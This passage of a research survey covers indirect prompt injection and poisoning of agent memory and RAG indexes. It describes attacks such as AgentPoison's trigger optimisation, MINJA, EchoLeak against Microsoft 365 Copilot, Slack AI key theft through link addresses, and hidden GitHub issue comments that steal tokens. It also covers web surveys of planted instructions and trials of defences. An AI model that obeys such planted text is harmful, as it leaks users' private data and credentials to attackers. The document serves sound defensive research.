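Suppose a tool returns a poisoned result in session 3. That result becomes part of $\tau_3$, so the update may write it into $M_3$, and the agent may retrieve it in session 4 or any later one. *MemoryDojo* changes the tool's result but not the users' requests, the system prompt or later tool results, so the attack can't depend on a special phrase in a user's request.

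*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can add a few records directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base. Each record pairs an ordinary request containing an optimised phrase with an example of the harmful action. The attack depends on the same phrase appearing in a later request. The agent then retrieves these records and tends to imitate them.

The attacker chooses the phrase by a method that is almost the opposite of building a hub, because the phrase moves any request that contains it into a part of the embedding space far from ordinary ones. If $t$ is the phrase, $q_1,\dots,q_m$ are sample requests and $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the centres of the clean clusters, the attacker minimises

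$$-\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\|E(q_j\oplus t)-c_n\big\|+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\|E(q_j\oplus t)-\bar E\big\|$$

where $\bar E$ is the mean embedding of the requests with the phrase added and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part pushes those requests away from the clean records, and the second pulls them together. With few clean records nearby, a handful of planted ones can fill the top-k. Further constraints favour phrases that read naturally and lead the model to the harmful action.

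Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, question answering and medical records. They report an 82% retrieval rate and a 63% end-to-end success rate, with planted records making up less than 0.1% of the memory. They also report an average success rate above 80%, which may use a narrower definition of success. If every end-to-end success required retrieval, the agents acted as the attacker intended about 77% of the time after retrieving a planted record. Like AgentPoison's 99% in the benchmark, these rates apply only to requests that contain the trigger phrase.

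*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker uses a shared agent as an ordinary user and sends queries that lead it to save misleading records. The agent may then retrieve those records when it works for other users. The attacker doesn't control what these users type, so MINJA can't insert an optimised phrase into their requests. The attacker chooses specific pairs of victim and target, so the attack presumably works only when a later request concerns the chosen victim.

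| Attack | How the record enters memory | Special phrase in the later user's request |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | The attacker adds it directly | Required |
| MINJA | The agent saves it after the attacker's queries | Not under the attacker's control |
| *MemoryDojo* | The agent saves it after reading a poisoned tool result | None |

MINJA and *MemoryDojo* include the admission stage, which most of the corpus experiments skip. A tester can study this stage by recording whether the agent saved the planted material, how the agent worded it, and whether later sessions retrieved it. Saved material can be retrieved in many sessions, so even a low success rate can add up. For example, if a record is retrieved in 10% of later sessions and the agent follows it in a fifth of those, it succeeds in 2% of sessions, or about four in 200.

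### Google's tests of Gemini

Models differ in how often they follow retrieved commands, and developers now train models to resist planted instructions.

Google has published several accounts of how it measures this for its Gemini models. Its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* deals specifically with indirect prompt injection. In a short commentary with the same title, Willison (2025) highlights the case where the agent has access to private data and the attacker wants that data sent out, for example by email. According to Willison, Google tests this in a hypothetical scenario with an agent that can send and retrieve information.

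Because Google's testers construct the scenario, the planted text probably doesn't have to outrank the contents of a real mailbox. If so, the success rate measures only the last stage, and it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating a user's risk.

Google DeepMind (2025) automated its attacks because finding weaknesses by hand is slow and models change quickly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a set of adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence they face, that run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Running the same set on each version can show whether a new model resists better than the last, although the results still depend on which attacks and scenarios Google included.

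SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. This suggests that testing a defence only with attacks that predate it will often underestimate the risk, but the count doesn't show by how much. Gemini 2.0 is also several generations old. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on realistic scenarios containing attacks generated by automated red-teaming.

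Google also uses human red-teamers for Workspace, its office software. A human team can test the whole chain if it sends an email from outside and lets the product's own search find it. If the team opens the email for the assistant, the test again covers only the last stage.

A per-attempt success rate can also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If a model obeys 2% of planted instructions and an attacker gets it to read 50 different ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one works, assuming the attempts are independent. The real chance could be much lower if one defence stops them all, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

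An operator that knows how often its own model obeys the commands it reads can multiply that rate by retrieval rates from its own corpus to estimate how often an attack would succeed. Suppose the help desk's model obeys 1% of the commands it reads. The test ticket reached the top five for 4% of questions, so a similar ticket would succeed on about one question in 2,500. If an optimised prefix reached the top five for 94% of the questions it targeted, which was the average in Chang's main test, the attack would succeed on about one targeted question in 106.

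## Weaknesses found in products, and planted instructions found on the web

Security researchers have shown that a planted text can get all the way through a product that companies rely on, which laboratory rates can't show. They attacked commercial assistants and reported what they found to the vendors. Several surveys published in 2026 provide evidence on whether anyone plants such texts outside a laboratory.

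### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider without a company account could steal data through it by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe an email attack that chained bypasses, evading the classifier Microsoft uses to detect planted instructions and getting around a safeguard that removes links.

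The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask, so Aim Labs used a technique it calls "RAG spraying". The attacker sends several emails, or one long email that the system splits into many chunks, with text worded to match questions an employee is likely to ask. This gives the attacker several chances to enter the top-k, much like planting one optimised passage for each cluster of questions, except that the attacker can guess the topics.

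Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the planted instructions made the assistant pick out sensitive data from its context and send it to the attacker's domain. Willison (2025) describes the general technique, which had already appeared in a dozen other products. The instructions tell the model to put private data into the address of a link, and the attacker's server records the data when it receives the request.

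An attack that leaks data through a link usually works only if someone clicks the link. In EchoLeak the data left automatically, which is why Aim Labs called it a zero-click attack. The attack still depended on retrieval, because the employee had to ask Copilot a question for which the attacker's email ranked highly enough to be retrieved.

Microsoft completed a fix in May 2025, about four months after the report, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 (critical), which measures how much damage an exploit could do rather than how often one would succeed.

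### A public channel in Slack

Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack that any member of the workspace could carry out. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members. Colleagues won't see the channel unless they search for it, but Slack AI searches every public channel, including those the person asking has never joined.

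In the demonstration, a developer keeps an API key, a password that one program uses to access another, in a private channel. The attacker, who can't read that channel, posts a message in the public channel that starts with the key's name and continues with an instruction. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns both messages. The model then shows a false error message with a link to log in again, and the key is in the link's address. If the developer clicks the link, the attacker's server receives the key.

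This attack needed very little retrieval engineering because the planted message named the thing the victim asked for. It works for the same reason that copying the target question does. The attacker has to know or guess the name, although PromptArmor noticed that the search also returned messages about other keys and suspected that a general message might work. Whether it would work depends on how many genuine messages about keys compete with it.

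The answer cited only the developer's private channel, and the planted message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, a user who asked for a manager's messages got a phishing link, and this time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. A tester therefore can't use the citations to work out what the model read.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on August 14, 2024. On August 19, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that members are meant to be able to search public channels. Slack was right that the developer was entitled to read both messages, but that doesn't answer the report, because permissions don't prevent the model from following instructions in one message about what to do with another.

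PromptArmor published its account the next day, and Willison (2024) summarized it the same day. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch one day later. That headline mentions only phishing, but the main demonstration showed the theft of private data, which is in the headline of Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels*.

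On the day of the report, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives. PromptArmor warned that an attacker might no longer need to belong to the workspace, since an employee could download a PDF with hidden instructions and upload it to Slack. The team had finished testing before the change, so this warning is a prediction, but it is reasonable given how the parsers described earlier treat hidden text.

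### Bug reports and calendar invitations

Anyone with an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, can use a web form to report a problem with a public project. Many projects now run AI agents that read these reports, called issues, as soon as they arrive. Other agents review proposed code changes, called pull requests.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) summarises earlier demonstrations of attacks on coding agents. Researchers used only pull request titles and issue comments to extract credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot agents running in GitHub's automation service. In another demonstration, an agent with access to private code read a malicious public issue and leaked the code.

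On this path, filing an issue starts the agent, and the software gives it the issue's text directly, so the text often doesn't have to rank highly in retrieval. The agent may also hold an access token that lets it change the project, in which case the attacker doesn't need a victim to click anything.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists calendar invitations, along with emails and documents, as places where attackers can plant instructions. An attacker probably needs to do little to get an invitation retrieved, because an assistant asked for today's schedule has to read every entry for the day, whoever sent it.

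### What a repaired flaw is evidence of

Each of these demonstrations shows that, at least once, a product took in a planted text, gave it to the model and let the model act on it, so none of the three terms in the chain was zero. But researchers normally publish the version that worked, without a count of failed drafts or a representative sample of users' questions, so nobody can calculate a success rate from a disclosure.

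EchoLeak and the Slack flaw no longer exist in the form the researchers reported. Operators can still use them as test cases to check whether their own assistants have the same combination of a channel open to outsiders, access to private data, and a way to send data out. A patch may close only the route that the researchers found. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a vendor can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on.

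EchoLeak counts as "Demonstrated" but not "Realized" under MITRE's definitions, because researchers exploited it and Microsoft knew of no attacker who had. To find out what attackers are doing, researchers have searched public sites for instructions addressed to AI systems.

### Five searches, five kinds of sample

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* has the most detailed count of planted instructions on the open web, based on a search of about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of several editions of the archive.

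Security companies have used their own monitoring data to find planted instructions on the web. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases in March 2026. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub.

| Survey | What it searched | How it found instructions | Published count |
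|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 1.2 billion web addresses | 3,963 phrases, then manual checks | 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages |
| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages | Phrases, then Gemini, then human review | None, only a relative change |
| Unit 42 | The company's monitoring data, size not stated | Detections in that data | 12 cases, plus percentages |
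| Sewani | Live websites | Forcepoint's monitoring data | 10 cases |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | Hidden text, then two language models, then manual review | 2,281 texts, 43 of them attacks |

A rate can be calculated for only two of the five, because the others lack a count or a known total. On the open web, the rate is about ten instructions per million addresses. Nakibly and Babo put it at roughly 13, but they include 3,312 instructions that the web researchers found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Those instructions don't belong in a rate for Common Crawl, because the researchers found them by searching the two services directly for suspicious phrases.

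Even ten per million is a misleading guide to how many people are involved, because the 9,676 pages belong to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts. One instruction template, which asks the model to tell a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. A site owner can put an instruction on hundreds of pages in an afternoon by adding one line to a page template.

### Who writes the instructions, and why

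Site operators wrote 81% of the planted instructions found in Common Crawl, on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that third parties had placed on a platform, such as job postings. Forum posts, comments and other user contributions accounted for only 220 instructions, or 1.8%.

Those last two groups most resemble a support ticket or a product review, because their authors don't control the site. Instructions planted by site operators still matter for an assistant that browses the web, because strangers run every site it visits.

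The next table gives the apparent aims of all 15,387 instructions collected, including those found through Censys and Shodan. An instruction could have more than one aim, so the counts add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
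| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions are requests for nonsense, such as a long list of random numbers. Some site owners evidently want to spoil the data that AI companies collect from their sites. Others add a request that any AI system include a certain word in its reply, which works much like the canary instructions that testers use.

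Google found similar motives. Its examples include jokes, requests to add context to a summary, advertising aimed at AI search tools, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found few attempts to steal data, and they were less sophisticated than the attacks researchers published in 2025.

Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the aims in Unit 42's monitoring data, second only to requests for irrelevant output at 28.6%. The nearest category in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which covers database and system commands, contains 157 instructions, or 1%. This gap doesn't show that destructive instructions are becoming more common, because the two studies define their categories differently and Unit 42 doesn't publish the total behind its percentages.

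Unit 42 grades severity by what a planted instruction's author intended, not by what happened, so it rates a hidden line telling an agent to delete its database as critical even though the agent may have no database. Google considered a similar line unlikely to succeed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Sewani says that an AI browser that can only summarise pages is a low risk, and that the possible damage grows with what the agent is allowed to do.

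Some cases are clearly criminal. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page that advertised military glasses at a fake discount and contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Other pages contained instructions meant to make agents send money or buy a subscription.

### Getting an agent to find the page

A planted web page also has to be retrieved, so the attacker has to get it into a search engine's results instead of a company's index. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first manipulated search rankings to make an agent more likely to find the site.

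Spammers have manipulated search rankings for decades, and they don't need access to an embedding model to do it. Software documentation is also a sensible disguise, because coding agents routinely look it up. These two campaigns are the clearest evidence in the surveys of criminals trying to get their pages retrieved, as well as writing the instructions on them. In most of the other cases, the author seems to have put an instruction on a page and waited for an AI system to read it.

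An instruction's location also affects whether a model receives it. In the web survey, 51% of the instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page. A loader that keeps only the page's text would discard these. With such a loader, an operator who multiplied the survey's rate by the number of pages its assistant reads would overestimate how many of the instructions reach the model.

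### Are there more of them?

Google repeated its search on several editions of the archive and found that malicious instructions rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That percentage is hard to interpret without the counts. The increase could easily be chance if the counts were small, such as a rise from 25 to 33, but not if they were in the thousands and came from unrelated sites. Because sites reuse templates, one large site could also produce most of the increase. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, which is a stronger claim than Google's figure can support.

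Many of the instructions aren't new. Of the pages that contained one in October 2025 and had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one then. This isn't the share of planted instructions that last a year, because the researchers started with instructions that were still online and so missed any that had already been removed.

A later check suggests faster turnover. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, 34% of the instructions placed in ordinary page elements were gone. They caution that some sites may have shown different content to an automated browser.

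Nakibly and Babo had a complete record of new GitHub issues and pull requests for four months, so they could measure growth properly. Hidden text addressed to AI systems rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million items between June and September 2026, and nearly all of the increase came from projects leaving hidden notes for their own agents. The monthly number of attacks was 15, 5, 8 and 4, with no clear trend, so counting all hidden instructions as attacks would have given the false impression that attacks more than doubled.

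### The 43 attacks on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo classified a text as an attack if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. A sentence that is an ordinary setting when a project's owner writes it can be an attack when a stranger writes it.

Their example from July 2026 is an issue filed with Google's Gemini CLI project. A person reading it sees a plausible crash report. The project's agents receive the raw text, which also contains a hidden comment. The comment is an instruction for the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy its access token to a place where a later step in the workflow might publish it.

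| Aim of the attack | Number |
|---|---|
| Steal passwords, tokens or other secrets | 19 |
| Use the agent for some other task | 16 |
| Forge the agent's decision about an issue or code change | 8 |

Forty-three attacks in 142.7 million items is one in 3.3 million. But nineteen of them targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk to a prominent project with a well-known agent.

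Nine attacks named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attackers could have learned only by reading the project's public workflow files. These attackers had what this report calls gray-box access, although no one had granted it to them.

There were fewer than 43 independent attackers. One account filed the same issue in 11 of its own projects on a single day, asking any agent that worked on the issue to promote the account. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an exploit works. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks, because such a service can receive a real password and the victim cannot know who is behind it.

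The survey covers only hidden text, so its total excludes attacks written in visible sentences. It also excludes the projects' own notes to their agents, which create another way to attack because anyone who can comment on an issue can type the same kind of note. Nakibly and Babo found 47 project notes that record an approval or a skipped check. They didn't test whether the agents check who wrote such a note, and they found no attacker who had copied a project's real format.

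### Attempts, obedience and harm

None of the surveys confirms that a planted instruction harmed a victim. Unit 42 knew of no case in which an attack like the one in the fake advertisement had succeeded against a real advertisement checker. This isn't strong evidence that no harm has occurred, because the surveys examined only what attackers published, and any harm would appear in the logs of whoever ran the agent.

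Nakibly and Babo did find one agent that obeyed an instruction, though a harmless one. The project Fleet asks any AI agent that fills in its pull request form to name its tool and model, and the agent in the example they examined did so.

Two teams tested the instructions they had collected. The web researchers chose 100 instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

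| Format of the page | Instruction followed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden on the page. With plain text, the rate at which small models followed the instruction reached 8%. The low rates for HTML and full responses are partly misleading, because many of those pages were too long for the model to process. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

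Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks offline against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When the researchers first removed hidden comments from the text, no model carried out any of the attacks. Neither experiment included retrieval, and the web trials tested whether a model would spoil a summary, not whether it would misuse a tool.

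Some of the GitHub attacks could still be tried on a newer or weaker agent. When Nakibly and Babo checked on November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged.

### What a public survey cannot reach

Researchers can't search other companies' inboxes, support tickets or internal wikis. An email like the one in EchoLeak or a message in a company's Slack workspace would never appear in Common Crawl. The archive also omits most social media. In addition, an attacker can show one page to an AI agent and another to everyone else.

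Phrase searches also miss instructions in a language or wording the researchers hadn't anticipated, and planted falsehoods, which contain no instruction to match. The surveys therefore provide almost no evidence about how often anyone tries the kind of corpus poisoning PoisonedRAG demonstrates.

An operator can search its own corpus, but should expect many false alarms. When Nakibly and Babo tried a phrase search on one month of GitHub text, 116 of the 123 candidates left after initial filtering were false positives, many of them from people discussing prompt injection. Of the items that reached manual review, a language model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They also found 11 attacks that the model had put in a different category.

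## Trials of defences at the point of retrieval

Operators can delete planted texts that have been found, but a defence also has to work on those that nobody has noticed. A defence can act before a document enters the index, when the retriever ranks the document, when software assembles the prompt, or after the model has read the document. Researchers have studied attacks more than defences. Mu and colleagues classified 28% of the RAG security literature they reviewed as work on data poisoning attacks and 15% as work on general defence frameworks.

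A filter that rejects every document stops every attack, so a low attack success rate means little unless the trial also measured how the filter affected answers to ordinary questions.

### Restricting who can write

The simplest rule is to index only documents from trusted sources, which *When Global Gating Is Enough* uses as a baseline. It blocked every planted hub but rejected every harmless document from an untrusted source. To wrongly reject no more than 1% of harmless documents, an operator would already have to trust the sources of 99% of them.

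That figure follows from the definition of the rule and assumes no attacker controls a trusted account. If 30% of the help desk's useful documents came from tickets and outside emails, the rule would remove all of those documents. The rule suits the wiki better, because the company can limit editing there without losing anything customers write.

### Checking each document on arrival

The paper's main proposal is a gate that looks for hubs before they enter the index. It keeps a set of sentinel questions, which stand in for what users might ask. For each sentinel $q_j$, the gate stores the similarity $\tau_j$ of the tenth-best text in the index. When a new document $d$ arrives, the gate computes the share of the $M$ sentinels whose top ten it would enter:

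$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[d\cdot q_j>\tau_j\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If $h(d)$ is above a set limit, the software holds the document for review.

The main test used 5,571 sentinels and 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and medicine. On average, a document enters the top ten for about 0.6 sentinels. The researchers set the limit at about four so that the gate would flag 1% of a separate set of harmless documents.

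They then built hubs aimed at single topics. The attacker knew about the gate but used different questions from the sentinels, and could accept a lower retrieval rate to reduce the chance of detection.

| Questions on the target topic that retrieved the hub | Hubs the gate caught |
|---|---|
| 93% | 100% |
| 59% | 100% |
| 25% | 92.5% |
| 7% | 35.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

The hubs in this test were vectors rather than texts, and most of those that escaped the gate had become too weak to be useful. When the researchers used HotFlip to write hubs as texts, the gate caught 91% on average over five runs and 79% in the worst run. It caught only 58% of the topic hubs built as vectors for E5-large, which had the most crowded embeddings of the five encoders tested. An effective hub in a small, isolated topic could also get past the gate.

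The gate's false alarms are a bigger practical problem than their overall rate suggests, because most of them probably fall on the documents that users retrieve most. The gate flagged 1.2% of randomly chosen documents but 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents retrieved most often. Natural hubs would therefore account for about 0.9 of those 1.2 percentage points. The researchers did not measure how much search quality would suffer if these documents stayed in quarantine. They suggest using a document's source to decide such cases.

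The gate added about 0.9 milliseconds to the 28 milliseconds the system needed to embed and index a document. It isn't designed to catch texts aimed at one known question, like those in PoisonedRAG, because such a text may enter the top ten for very few sentinels. The trial excluded adaptive attacks that use several documents.

### Scanning for hubs already in the index

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner for existing indexes. The scanner runs thousands of sample queries, counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results, and flags items whose counts are far above the median. It also checks whether the queries that retrieve an item cover unrelated topics, since an ordinary document mostly matches questions on its own subject.

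The researchers planted ten hubs in each of two image collections and five in a text collection. Each collection held about 5,000 items. In each image collection, the scanner's ten highest-scoring items included nine of the ten hubs, and its top 20 included all ten. In the text collection, the top five items were the five hubs. The researchers optimised the hubs as vectors without trying to evade the scanner, and they leave adaptive attackers to future work.

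Hubs aimed at one topic were harder to find. When the index also contained 15 harmless hubs, these filled the short review list, so the scan found none of the ten planted topic hubs. The scan found all ten when it used only questions on the target topic.

This seems to conflict with *When Global Gating Is Enough*, which found no reliable benefit from checking each topic separately. Much of the difference may come from how items are flagged in each method. In the scan across all topics, a topic hub still outscored an ordinary item about 99.5% of the time, so a fixed score threshold might have caught hubs that a list limited to ten items missed.

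To measure false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages with nothing planted. None scored above 10, while the planted hubs in the smaller collections had scored 13 to 17. The gap is encouraging, but the collections differed greatly in size. An operator who reviewed the top 0.1% of scores instead of using a fixed limit would have to check 1,000 harmless passages.

A scan doesn't change search results unless somebody removes an item, so the main burden is staff time. But a hub can affect answers until the next scan finds it.

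### Hybrid search and retrained retrievers

Hybrid search could work as a defence because a text optimised for an encoder may contain few of the question's words. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this idea on posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack planted two documents, and both had to enter the top five. The hybrid score was

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

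where $\hat v$ is the embedding similarity and $\hat b$ the BM25 score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each question. Thornton tried values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for $\alpha$. The last column below adds a second condition, that the planted documents rarely appear for harmless questions.

| Search | Attacker optimised for | Stored texts | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and rarely seen elsewhere |
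|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | Embeddings | 67,941 | 19 of 50 (38%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Hybrid | Embeddings | 67,941 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Hybrid | Both scores | 2,000 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 5 to 11 of 25 (20–44%) |

Thornton concludes that hybrid search still makes attacks much harder, comparing the 38% in the first row with the 20–44% in the last, but those figures measure different things. On each measure, the informed attacker did better against hybrid search than the original attacker did against embeddings alone. The smaller corpus probably explains part of this, because fewer texts compete for retrieval, but Thornton reports no embedding-only run on the same 2,000 texts. Thornton also didn't measure how hybrid search affected ordinary questions.

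An attacker may need to know very little of the question. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports an exposure rate of 39.5% under hybrid search on 162 long questions, using only two words chosen at random from each question. Hybrid search therefore looks most useful against texts optimised only for an encoder, such as the universal passages that failed against BM25.

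An operator can also train the retriever to rank planted texts lower. *RAGuard* (2026) tested this on Natural Questions with 10% poisoning. The retrained version found more of the relevant texts, with recall in the top five rising from 0.259 to 0.319, but 7.2% of attacks still succeeded. A second filter at the answering stage reduced that to zero, with recall at 0.314. This defence did not appear to harm retrieval in that test, since the original retriever's recall was only 0.282 on a clean corpus.

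### Filtering results before they reach the prompt

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, put a filter between the retriever and the model. For each candidate page, the filter combines the page's relevance to the question ($r$), signs of search abuse such as repeated keywords ($a$), and how much the text resembles an instruction ($i$):

$$s=\sigma(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4 ar+\beta_5 ir)$$

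The function $\sigma$ converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1, and training sets $b$ and the weights $\beta$. The two products let a warning sign count for more, or less, on a page that ranks highly. The software goes down the top 100 results, skips any page that scores above a limit, and stops when it has kept ten. The researchers set the limit so that the filter removed at most 0.5% of clean results in a calibration set.

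The researchers tested the filter on 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 questions. For each question, they built four planted pages, each using a different method to rank highly. Exposure is the share of the 1,200 cases in which the planted page was among the ten results the model would receive. They measured search quality (nDCG@10) on a copy of the corpus without planted pages.

| Retriever | Exposure, no filter | Exposure, filter | Search quality, no filter | Search quality, filter | Clean results wrongly removed |
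|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.660 | 0.658 | 0.59% |
| Hybrid | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.62% |
| Latent semantic analysis | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.300 | 0.299 | 0.65% |

The filter removed about five in six planted pages and barely reduced search quality, although it slightly exceeded the 0.5% limit on the test questions. The first column shows that hybrid search alone gave almost no protection against pages written to match keywords.

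Using several signals seems to have kept the loss of search quality small. A filter using only the abuse signs reduced average exposure about as much, to 0.14, but lowered search quality by 0.11. A filter using only the instruction score lowered search quality by less than 0.01 but left average exposure at 0.42. The researchers didn't test the same model without the two products, so whether the products helped is unknown.

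Using the risk score to rerank pages instead of removing them reduced exposure to 0.08 with hybrid search, but search quality dropped by 0.06. With BM25, exposure stayed at 0.88. Removing pages gave more consistent results across retrievers.

These results don't show that the filter prevents hijacking. In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues chose 104 cases in which the planted page had entered the top five, and gave the retrieved results to two small language models. The filter removed the page in 83 cases. But even with the filter off, neither model clearly followed the planted instruction in any case, and four cases remained unresolved. The follow-up therefore can't show whether the filter would protect a model that does follow such instructions.

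The trial also doesn't cover learned dense encoders, such as those in the white-box experiments. It used latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives vectors from word counts. The signs of abuse that the filter checks for are mostly keyword tricks, and nobody has tested whether these signs would reveal a text optimised for a neural encoder.

The filter was trained on all four page types, and no attacker adapted to it. Even so, its performance varied with the type of instruction. For the hardest category under hybrid search, exposure was still 0.50 with the filter on.

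### Comparing passages and combining answers

Other defences, such as RobustRAG and TrustRAG, check the retrieved texts against one another. RobustRAG answers from each text separately and then combines the answers, so one planted text can spoil only one of them. TrustRAG filters out suspicious clusters of texts, then asks the model to resolve conflicts between the remaining texts and its own knowledge.

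In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, TrustRAG was generally effective, but in many settings its accuracy was well below that of an undefended system not under attack. Most of these drops exceeded 20%. Rewording the user's question before the search was largely ineffective on nearly all datasets.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show how much the results depend on what counts as a successful attack. They adapted both defences to a common system with Contriever and Llama 3 8B, and also tested a prompt warning about unreliable evidence. They scored each response first by whether it contained the attacker's false answer, then by whether a language model judged that it endorsed that answer. The table gives their results for 100 questions from Natural Questions with the smaller of two attack sizes, nominally one planted passage per question.

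| Defence | Contains the false answer | Endorses the false answer | Change in clean answers that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 | – |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 42 | 20 | +1 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 | +9 |
| Warning in the prompt | 70 | 55 | −1 |

RobustRAG looks slightly better than TrustRAG in the first column, but TrustRAG looks much better in the second. The columns differ because TrustRAG's answers often mention the false claim to reject it. The warning worsened the results on both measures.

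A defence can also cause new failures. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 responses but added it to 20 others. When Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only six of the additions.

The judge wasn't very reliable either. It gave no clear verdict on many answers, including 139 of TrustRAG's answers to 200 clean Natural Questions queries. The trial therefore doesn't show how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy on ordinary questions.

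Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system decline to answer when the retrieval scores show unusual gaps or spread. On HotpotQA, two such detectors each caught 59 of 60 responses containing the false answer when the attack planted one passage per question, but neither caught any of 96 when it planted five. The original PoisonedRAG experiments used five texts per question, so a test with only one would not have covered a well-known attack.

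### Reading the model's activations

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, look for poisoning inside the language model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. RevPRAG collects the activations for the prompt's last token from every layer and gives them to a small neural network, which learns to place similar cases close together. Training uses groups of three: an example $x_a$, another from the same class $x_p$, and one from the other class $x_n$. The network minimises

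$$L=\max\big(\text{Dist}(x_a,x_p)-\text{Dist}(x_a,x_n)+\text{margin},\,0\big)$$

The loss is zero when the example from the other class is farther away than the example from the same class by at least the margin. To classify a new response, RevPRAG finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

Across five models and three question-answering datasets, RevPRAG caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned responses and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. The check took about two milliseconds. It leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does not make retrieval worse.

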